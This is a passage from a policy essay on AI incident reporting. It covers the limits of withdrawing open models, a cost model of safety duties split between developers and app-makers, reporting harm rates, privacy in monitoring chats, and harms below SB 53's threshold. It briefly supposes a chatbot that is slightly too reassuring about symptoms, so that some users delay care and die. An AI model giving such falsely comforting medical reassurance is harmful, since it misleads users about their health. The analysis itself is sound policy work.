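Defenders of these duties can reply that even a partial withdrawal does some good. Law-abiding companies would stop using the model, the main download sites would remove it, and casual users would have to search for a copy. Developers can also use a report about one open model to improve the next. Publishers cannot see how others use their open models, and California's modest remedy is to require its emergency office to accept incident reports from the public too. These measures do little against a determined criminal with a dangerous model, so the important checks on such models have to come before release.

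Lawmakers could also place the duties on the businesses that build products with the model, since those businesses do see their users. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a rule that binds only those businesses can make products less safe. Suppose a model's developer and an app-maker each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished app, because customers value it, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. A company that adds *x* units then makes a profit of *x* − *x*<sup>2</sup> on them, which is highest when *x* is 0.5. With no rule, each adds 0.5, so the app's safety is 1.0.

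Now suppose a law requires only the app-maker to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can add no safety of its own, because the app-maker must make up the difference. The developer's gain rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the app-maker's falls from 0.75 to 0.09. The app ends up at 0.9, which is less safe than before. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both parties avoid this problem. Their model covers safety standards, not incident reports, but a developer that leaves all the monitoring to its customers would save money in much the same way.

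### Harm without an incident

Some harm never produces an event that anyone could report. Suppose a chatbot is slightly too reassuring about symptoms, and one user in 100,000 puts off seeing a doctor until it is too late. Among a hundred million users, that is 1,000 people. Patients often come in late, so their doctors would see nothing unusual, and the provider would see only ordinary conversations.

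The remedy is to report rates as well as incidents. Drug regulators search health records for patterns that no single doctor could see, and OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users show that a chatbot provider can measure how often a problem occurs. Suppose dangerous reassurance normally occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 cases, give or take 10 or so by chance. If an update doubled the rate, the next sample would contain about 200, a rise too large to attribute to chance. A law could require providers to measure certain rates after every major update and report any large rise.

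Article 72 comes close to this for high-risk systems, but ordinary chatbots are not in that category. Rates also leave out anything the provider has not thought to count, and they cannot show what happened to the user after the conversation ended.

### The privacy of conversations

To notice harm, companies usually have to look at what people write, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A law that requires companies to read those messages to protect other rights interferes with the right to privacy. It may also drive away the people it is meant to help, since someone with suicidal thoughts may stop writing about them if a stranger could be reading.

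Software does most of the reading, but its mistakes also expose private conversations to staff. Suppose a program flags 99% of users in serious danger and 1% of everyone else. If one user in 10,000 is in danger, among a million users it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999. Staff who reviewed every flag would read the conversations of about 100 people for each one who needed help.

Providers can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. They can measure rates on conversations stripped of names and other details, delete the samples afterwards, and send the authority only totals. When a program flags a user, the chatbot can offer a crisis line without an employee reading the conversation. These measures work well for finding out whether a model has become more dangerous. They are less useful when a particular person needs help immediately, and in those cases a society has to choose how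 much privacy to give up to rescue more people. The provider should at least tell users which choice it has made.

### Rights harms below the threshold

Legislators set SB 53's threshold with catastrophes in mind. Hiring software that rejects hundreds of qualified women would not meet it, nor would a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl. The chatbot cases now before the San Francisco courts probably would not either, even though people died, because a death counts only if it results from a catastrophe, tampering or a loss of control.

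The main argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce more reports than the authority could handle. If providers had to report every conversation that might have violated someone's rights, and one in a million did, a chatbot with a billion conversations a week would generate 1,000 reports a week. Reading them would leave the EU's 36 evaluators no time for other work. Other authorities also deal with many of these harms. European data protection law, for instance, already requires companies to report most leaks of personal data within 72 hours.

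But that law covers leaks, so it doesn't help a woman who never learns that software rejected her application. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights, so in principle a provider would have to report such a case. But the provider must first conclude that its own product, or a customer's use of it, broke the law. Few companies will do that within 15 days unless someone complains, and the applicant can't complain about software she doesn't know was used.

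A law could require immediate reports of deaths, escapes from control and serious breaches, and regular totals for everything else. Large developers already send California's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could also include the number of complaints about intimate images, discrimination and self-harm, and what the company did about them. A few officials could read the summaries, but they would also have to check that each company makes it easy to complain. Otherwise, a company could report fewer complaints by making them harder to submit.
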